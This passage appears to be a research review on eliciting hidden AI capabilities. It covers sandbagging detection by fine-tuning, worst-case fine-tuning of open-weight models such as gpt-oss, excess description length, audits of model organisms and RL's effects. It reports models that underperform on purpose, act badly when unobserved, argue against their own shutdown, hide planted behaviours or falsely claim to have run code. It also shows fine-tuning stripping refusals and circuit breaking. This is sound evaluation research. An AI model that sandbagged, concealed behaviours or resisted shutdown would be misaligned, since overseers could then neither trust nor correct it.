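Fine-tuning produced false positives because a model's score can rise even if it was not sandbagging. An honest model may still perform below its best, and a good demonstration can show it how long to reason or how to set out an answer. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious. The trusted reference model improved by 10 points on some reasoning problems, even when the demonstration was a programming task.

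Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case of teaching. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Scores rose to nearly 100% in most cases, for both honest and sandbagging models. The tester mistakenly believed these scores measured performance on new games.

The blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test, which probably inflated the gains as well. If scores vary by chance between stages, the highest is likely to be partly luck, and this affects every model.

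Even when a model really was sandbagging, the size of the rise in its score after fine-tuning can mislead. Oak's trigger raised its hacking score by only 13 points, compared with 35 from fine-tuning. The test doesn't show whether the demonstration taught Oak something or brought out ability that the trigger had left unused.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score was low, so it can fine-tune every model before testing and use the higher score, as long as the fine-tuning demonstration doesn't give away the answers. Detection still matters if the developer wants to know whether its training is producing models that hide things. The game can't give a reliable error rate for either purpose, since it involved one blue team and two main sandbagging models, both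 built from the same Llama model.

Researchers are also looking for methods that affect honest models less. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as still the most widely adopted approach, but proposes intervening on selected attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. It reports that this can reveal hidden capabilities while barely changing the accuracy of honest models. This would help reduce false positives, although the evidence comes from models that researchers had prompted or trained to underperform, including the two kinds from *The Elicitation Game*.

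### Testing open models before release

Fine-tuning is most directly useful as a test when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't take them back. It matters less here whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it, because an attacker can do either. The developer needs to know how dangerous the model could become with a realistic amount of effort.

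OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI systems improving themselves, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little more training.

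They made two comparisons. One was with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights were not public and that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The other was with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models that attackers could already download.

Fine-tuning made a substantial difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one set of written questions, the released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate score of human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation,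 it was about level with o3.

The gains in security were small enough to be due to chance. The original model did not refuse the security tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Neither it nor o3 ever succeeded in attacking a simulated network without hints. Repeated attempts could have made up for some of these weaknesses, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on professional-level security puzzles, which would be practical only for an attacker whose failures go unnoticed.

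OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing them much. They had not fine-tuned the competing models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, which makes their conclusion about the added risk more cautious. But they admit that they may not have found the worst case for their own model, since their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

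METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, including one to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of skill. The sixth, which asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, was only partly addressed. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but did not say what they were. Without knowing these thresholds, outsiders can check whether OpenAI tried hard to bring out the model's capabilities, but not whether the result was close to a threshold.

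The conclusion is also out of date. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in security. In 2025, OpenAI could find it reassuring that even o3 was below High. Closed models such as Mythos Preview have since become far more capable at security, so a comparison with the best closed model is no longer reassuring in itself.

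Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with comparing a new model to existing open models. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. Developers therefore also need to assess a model's absolute level of capability.

Other developers have also used this test. Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) says that the company evaluated Inkling and a smaller version itself, had four outside organisations test them, and ran a fine-tuning study meant to find their worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA's page on Inkling mentions tests on versions with refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add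 material risk beyond that of existing open models. This again compares one open model with others, though the company acknowledges that a release can be unsafe even if the model does not advance the frontier. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful skills easier to use.

Scale AI's BioRiskEval extends the approach to open models trained on biological data. It tests how far fine-tuning and other common techniques can recover knowledge that the developers tried to keep out. In November, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. It asks developers to consider the whole range of modified versions others might make, which is a much larger job than fine-tuning one model in two areas.

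### Skills beyond the best demonstrations

Fine-tuning needs good demonstrations or reliable grading, and a developer may have neither for the skills that matter most. If a model is better than any human at a task, every human demonstration is weak. The experiment with Llama 7B suggests that a model trained on weak demonstrations may end up somewhat better than its demonstrators but still far below its own best, and that more demonstrations of the same quality won't help. A tester without a password to reveal the model's full ability could easily mistake this level for its limit.

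Fine-tuning a model on another model's demonstrations might also make it perform worse, even if every demonstration is correct. Taylor and colleagues point out that reasoning models often develop their own style of working through problems, which this training could disrupt.

RL doesn't need demonstrations, but a person or program must be able to recognise success. This is realistic for exploits but much harder for a research plan whose value may take years to establish. Even with perfect grading, the model has to succeed occasionally before RL can reinforce anything.

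If the tester can't grade the answers either, the remaining option is to train on tasks that people can check and hope the improvement carries over. The improvement carried over for Cedar but not for Oak.

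## Telling an elicited capability from a taught one

It matters whether the one demonstration taught Oak to hack better or only brought out what it could already do, because that helps us judge who else could get the same result. Using a latent capability takes a good prompt or a handful of examples, while adding one the model lacks requires collecting material that teaches it and paying for the training.

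A model's score can rise after training because the training elicited a capability it already had or because it taught the model a new one. To distinguish the two, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting how many bits the model had to learn from the training data to reach the higher score.

### Counting what a model learns

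If a model assigns a probability of p to the right answer, its loss on that question is −log₂ p bits. A model that guesses evenly among four options assigns the right one a probability of 25%, so its loss is 2 bits. At a probability of 81%, the loss is about 0.3 bits.

Loss is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice has the answers to a set of questions and wants to send them to Bob, who has the questions and an identical copy of the model. With a good code, an answer that the model considers likely takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. The ideal length equals the loss. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and later answers usually take fewer bits. At the end, Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The length of the whole message is

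ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it.

Some of those bits only settle individual answers that even the trained model can't predict. If its average loss on new questions is L, they come to about n · L. The rest measures what the model absorbed from the examples and can apply to new questions. Donoway and colleagues call this the excess description length (EDL):

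EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Equivalently, EDL adds up how much worse the model was before each example than it is at the end of training.

Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 four-option questions, and each model's loss starts at 2 bits and ends at 0.3. The first model's loss drops to its final level after two examples, so its EDL is 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples and averages 1.15 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.15 − 0.3) = 850 bits. Comparing scores before and after training would show no difference between the two models. If the answers were random, the loss on new questions would stay at 2 bits however long training lasted, and the EDL would be zero.

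The two examples may only have shown the first model which of its existing skills the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all sensible replies. One solved example may be enough to show which kind of reply is wanted.

A tester can learn more by repeating the fine-tuning with training sets of different sizes. In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the set grows, because the later examples add almost nothing. In teaching, it rises at first. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model in which a task depends on K separate facts. Each example shows one fact at random, and once the model has seen a fact, its loss on questions about it drops by Δ. The expected EDL after n examples is then roughly

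EDL ≈ K · Δ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

The table applies this formula to 100 facts, with Δ = 1.7 bits, and compares the result with the model that needed only two examples.

| Training examples | Elicited: EDL in bits (per example) | Taught: EDL in bits (per example) | Taught: final loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 (0.34) | 0.8 (0.08) | 1.84 |
| 180 | 3.4 (0.02) | 91 (0.51) | 0.58 |
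| 1,000 | 3.4 (0.003) | 170 (0.17) | 0.30 |

With ten examples, the taught model has the *lower* EDL because it has learned a few facts that rarely come up in the test. Its loss has barely changed, while the elicited model's loss has already reached its final level. A small EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if performance has also improved a lot.

### Format, training speed and noise

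A model new to a task has to learn the format of the answers as well as their content. If the training answers read "The answer is B" and the model would otherwise write only "B", the first examples take many extra bits to encode. The model soon learns the phrase, and the extra bits disappear. EDL per example therefore falls early, as it does in elicitation, even if the model has yet to learn anything about the subject.

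Accuracy can mislead in the same way, because an automatic grader may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens, or teaching the format beforehand with clear instructions or a few solved examples.

EDL also depends on how the tester trains the model. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a very low one makes a model improve slowly even at something it could already do. The 850 bits in the example could therefore come from a learning rate that was too low. Comparisons between models or tasks mean little unless the training procedure is the same.

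Small values are also hard to measure. Loss varies from question to question, and if its standard deviation is 0.5 bits, the sum over 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 16 bits. A tester could easily tell 3.4 bits from 850, but not from zero. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting confidence intervals, especially for small training sets. Their theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to apply to RL.

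### A few bits, a few parameters

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of its best performance. Teaching a capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

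The most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, made a task that had looked like teaching look like elicitation. The information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew the difference came from prior knowledge. When they shuffled the answers among the questions, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and the tasks were ordinary, so these results are only weak evidence about exploit development in a frontier model.

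Testers can also limit what training adds by restricting how many parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by Donoway and others, restricted training to randomly chosen parameters. Training only 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Fully fine-tuning such a model usually changes billions.

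If training only 100 parameters is enough to produce a skill, most of that skill must already have been in the model, because 100 parameters can't hold a new body of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text. The estimate comes from whole models trained on facts, and small changes to an existing model may work differently. But even at 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters would hold only 200 bytes.

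Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small add-on to its frozen weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model, even the smallest standard adapter has about 3 million parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) designed a smaller one that changes each layer only along directions already prominent in its weights and lets many layers share the same few parameters. They used RL to train a version with 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 parameters, the score reached 95%.

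Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with the same adapters, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suspect this is because a demonstration includes much incidental wording, and supervised training tries to reproduce all of it. The right-or-wrong grade in RL carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about success, and irrelevant details average out over many attempts. The number of parameters needed to elicit a skill therefore depends on the training method as well as the model. A tester who tried only supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters would have seen about half of the improvement.

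Some of that improvement may have little to do with mathematics. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used a baseline from another team's work, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. That is 12 points higher than the first baseline, which suggests that something in the first set-up, perhaps the prompt or answer format, lowered the model's score. Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full training raised it to 55.2%.

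Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. If so, the result is weaker evidence about learning to reason in general, but it fits the idea of elicitation well, since a model already trained on such problems has less left to learn.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues look for hidden behaviours using limited-parameter fine-tuning, which restricts the trainable parameters. They study propensities, such as whether a model is already inclined to write angry replies.

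The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, picks a random fraction of the parameters, and trains only those, usually for 100 steps. A language model then scores how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor repeats the process with all the parameters and calculates the *recovered elicitability*:

R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

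If full training gives a score of 80 and training 5% of the parameters gives 60, R is 60/80, or 0.75. The idea is that fewer parameters need training when the model already has the behaviour in some form. But some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so R means little by itself. Kane and colleagues therefore compare it with R for control models, which they believe lack the behaviour, or for control datasets of other behaviours that they don't believe the model is hiding.

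They first tried the method on five model organisms they made from Qwen3-8B. Each had a bad habit that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its responses. The habits were endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out risks, abandoning long tasks partway, arguing against its own shutdown, and recommending tempting quick fixes. Each organism had a control model trained on similar prompts to behave well throughout.

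Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the organisms from their controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 examples of the relevant habit, without the system prompt that triggered it. With 5% of the parameters trainable, each organism showed its habit more strongly than its control did. For most habits, the gap was widest when 3–10% of the parameters were trainable. With far fewer, neither model learned anything, and with all of them trainable, the controls learned the habit as well.

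An auditor of a new model may have no clean version to compare it with, so Kane and colleagues trained each organism on all five habits and checked whether it learned its own most readily. Four did, recovering almost all of the habit at 5%. The fifth, which abandoned tasks, did not, and the other models also struggled to learn that habit. A low R can therefore mean that a behaviour is hard to learn, and an auditor who took it to mean the model lacked the behaviour would have been wrong about this organism.

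The next test used seven models from *AuditBench* that had also been trained not to confess their planted behaviours. Here the examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks and urging rapid deployment. The method still separated all seven models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter's parameters were trainable. These models may have been easier cases than the rest of *AuditBench*, because Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly before fine-tuning.

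They also tested two open models with behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if distressed after several rounds of conversation. It recovered this behaviour with 15–25% of the adapter's parameters trainable, while two control models did not. Kane and colleagues also compared distress with two arbitrary behaviours, answering in Greek and filling replies with references to birds. Training 5% of the parameters was enough for distress, while the other two behaviours needed at least 25%. The two estimates for distress differ considerably, so an auditor should try a range of fractions.

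The other model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Chowdhury and colleagues had caught falsely claiming to have run code, but never lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods work so differently, but it doesn't prove that the model never lashes out, since both methods could miss the same behaviour.

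The method can't find a behaviour that nobody has thought of, because the auditor must supply examples of it. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues don't report rates of false alarms or misses, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. For now, the method is best suited to checking for a specific suspected behaviour when prompting hasn't elicited it.

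### What fine-tuning leaves in place

If a small amount of training can bring out a skill, a small amount may also have been enough to hide it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence of this inside small models whose training they fully controlled.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count how often a letter appears in a string, using many examples of counting *a* and very few of counting *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every fine-tuning answer right by counting *a* and adding one, and it failed on strings that broke the pattern. Judging by its outputs, it also seemed to have lost its ability to count *a*.

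Models fine-tuned at a low learning rate still had their old ability to count *a*s. When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, the models could count *a*s again. A simple classifier could also read the number of *a*s from the models' internal activity. They call the small change added by fine-tuning a *wrapper*, because it changes how the model uses an ability without removing it. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes changed the models more.

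They also tested models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned some of these to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. For comparison, they trained a model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. One of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the fine-tuned model was at 56% and the comparison model at 31%. After 300, they were at 69% and 44%. By 3,000, the comparison model had reached 81%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 75%.

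These percentages are noisy (another fine-tuned model fell from 88% to 50% between two measurements), but the general pattern is clear. The comparison model could learn to write twists, but it took longer than a model that had only learned to avoid them. The models were tiny, and the wrappers around a large model's skills may be less tidy.

### Leaving a topic out of pretraining

Developers who want a model to lack a capability, rather than just not show it, can try to keep the relevant material out of its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all of the data, and for others they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

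The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used the same filter on the main pretraining data, but in the final phase a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored close to chance on the most demanding test of the removed biology, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers.

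O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific papers about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but restored none of the missing biology in the filtered models. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, while filtering prevents the model from learning most of it.

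Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The collection of biology texts they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Those texts are a fairly harmless substitute for weapons research, which would take rarer expertise to collect. It is unknown how much of that research an attacker would need.

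Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A good score with such help doesn't show that the model has the capability on its own, but that may not matter to a user who has access to the right papers. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages. But fine-tuning the models and also giving them the passages defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried.

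Filtering training data probably works better for some traits than for others. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models *easier* to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while propensities such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. Filtering is awkward for security skill because, if Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits really grew out of general programming skill, a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful.

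The evidence on biology comes from multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the rest of biology or learn it from fewer examples.

### A sharp line or a scale of cost

These experiments compare clear cases, such as a model that has practised multiplication with one that hasn't, and the results differ by a factor of ten or more. Many real capabilities lie in between. Suppose a model already knows 90 of the 100 facts in the earlier example. It has only ten left to learn, so its EDL levels off at about 17 bits instead of 170. If it knew 99, its EDL would level off at about 1.7 bits. This series has no natural point at which teaching becomes elicitation.

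The superficial alignment hypothesis is, roughly, that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and that later training mainly makes them accessible. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures accessibility by the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a chosen level of performance on a task. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small change to the weights. In mathematics, translation and following instructions, pretrained models could often already perform strongly, but the program needed could be megabytes or even gigabytes long. After further training, less than a kilobyte was enough.

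On this account, a pretrained model may "have" a capability that would take a gigabyte to bring out, and whether to call that capability latent becomes a matter of convention. The answer also depends on the level of performance, since a capability may be latent at the level of a competent student but missing at the level of an expert. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers provided about two-thirds of the average improvement from full training across the six benchmarks, and 196 numbers provided 87%.

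The distinction still usefully describes the two ends of the scale. If one demonstration unlocks a skill, a developer should assume that anyone with access to fine-tuning can unlock it. If 300 million tokens of specialist text fail to unlock it, the skill is out of reach for most people who might misuse it, though perhaps not for a government. A developer can report both results without deciding whether the model really has the skill, as long as it states the amount of data, the training method, the starting model and the level of performance reached.

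Counting bits leaves out the work of finding them, however. The 26 bytes that improved Qwen's mathematics came from three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 graded attempts. Anyone who receives those bytes can copy them without repeating that work, but the first person to find them needs the problems, a way to grade the answers and computing time. The password in the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues is a more extreme case, since it is easy to use but could take someone years of trying prompts to find.

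## Capabilities gained through reinforcement learning

RL can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, which makes it unclear what RL adds. If it turns rare successes into reliable ones, a tester could learn much of what the finished model will do by sampling the base model many times. If it creates capabilities that the base model lacked, sampling would not reveal them, because they would first appear during RL training.

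### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RL creates nothing new comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL in which a program graded the answers. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, ranging from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME24, a difficult competition. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

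The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt per problem. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the pattern was the same in the other two areas. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128.

A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen:

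| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.001% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model reliable on one problem and almost unable to solve another that it could sometimes solve before. Testing with one attempt per problem can make this look like a large improvement, while testing with 256 attempts reveals the loss. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the average score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling.

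Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had answered 25 of these problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RL-trained model had also answered 25, with sound reasoning for 23.

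The paper also argues that the base model was already likely to produce the RL-trained model's solutions, but the supporting analysis covers only two problems. A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, is more convincing. The distilled model stayed well above its base model as k rose, so pass@k can detect an expansion of ability.

Later small studies had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The model before RL solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of RL raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, but that the base model solved more problems than the RL-trained model when both had 64 attempts at each. It calls this result decisive,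 which is too strong for a test with 30 problems, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

Sampling the base model heavily would give excellent early warning of capabilities gained through RL if these results held everywhere, but the models were small by current standards, and Yue and colleagues allow that longer training, better exploration or many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce something new. Increasing the attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly but didn't change the outcome. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* likewise concludes that sustained RL can modestly improve reasoning in models with room to improve.

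### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that RL seems to add nothing because researchers test it on problems where the base model has little left to learn. They invented a task that pretraining could not have covered. Its 25 functions alter a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and have meaningless names such as func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it had memorised what each function does. They then used RL on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded the model only for a correct final string. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

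| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. Extra attempts narrowed the gap between the models on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues had found, but widened it on harder problems. With five nested functions, a model trained by RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts.

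RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On problems with three functions, the starting model ignored the nesting more than half the time. After RL on pairs of functions, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

The improvement carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on strings alone raised accuracy with three numbers from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic arithmetic. A model without those basics failed completely. A developer who tested only the task used in training would have missed this gain.

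Other experiments give conflicting results on how well RL teaches models to combine separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on individual mathematical skills scored well on each but rarely solved problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded combining skills. That doesn't explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), in which RL used chains of three to five sub-problems. Models improved if their earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but otherwise made no progress despite having the individual skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise conclude from program-writing tasks that fine-tuning gives models the ability to combine skills and that RL maintains this ability without deepening it.

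In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) agree with Yuan and colleagues. They pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After RL, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

### What the base model needs

The amount and kind of pretraining may explain much of this disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied both pretraining and RL. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied RL with problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

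On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved the single-attempt score but not pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the problems used for RL training took 11 to 14 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's *edge of competence*, where the model usually fails but can solve some problems if given many attempts. Much easier problems leave the model little to learn, and it almost never earns a reward on much harder ones.

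Another experiment varied how often the pretraining data mentioned a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When examples in that setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to produce the skill there. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems of 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had needed only two. If larger models behave similarly, a developer who filters a topic out of pretraining would have to remove nearly all of it, because RL can build on the little that remains.

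Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes a base model's ability to sometimes produce complete solutions from its ability to carry out every step of a solution when asked for that step alone. Qu tested whether the second ability is enough, using two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu fine-tuned small models in different ways, measured them with 64 attempts on each of 150 problems, and then applied the same RL to all of them. The table shows some of the results.

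| Fine-tuning before RL | Model | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Both operations and 100 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Both operations and 300 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
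| One operation and 300 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% |

Every model in the first two rows could do both operations perfectly, so knowing the steps was not enough for Qwen3-1.7B. A few hundred examples combining the two operations gave RL some behavior to reinforce.

The Gemma result should worry anyone who relies on sampling. The model had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, and after RL it solved nearly half of them on the first try. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, or roughly one success in 21,000 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, a tester would have had about a 64% chance of seeing no successes at all. The base model did show signs of the capability, but too rarely for an ordinary pass@64 test to detect reliably.

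Testing the separate steps can also mislead. The model in the last row scored zero when Qu asked for the second operation alone, yet it used that operation correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether measuring the steps improves on predictions made from complete solutions. The models and tasks were also very simple.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how both sides can be right. They start from a common form of RL that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. Training looks for the distribution of answers q that maximises

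average reward − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution, KL is a standard measure of how far q has moved away from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Physicists use a quantity called free energy to describe a similar trade-off between energy and disorder, which gives the account its name. The best possible q for a given prompt is

q(y) = p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the probability the base model already gave an answer by an amount that depends on the reward.

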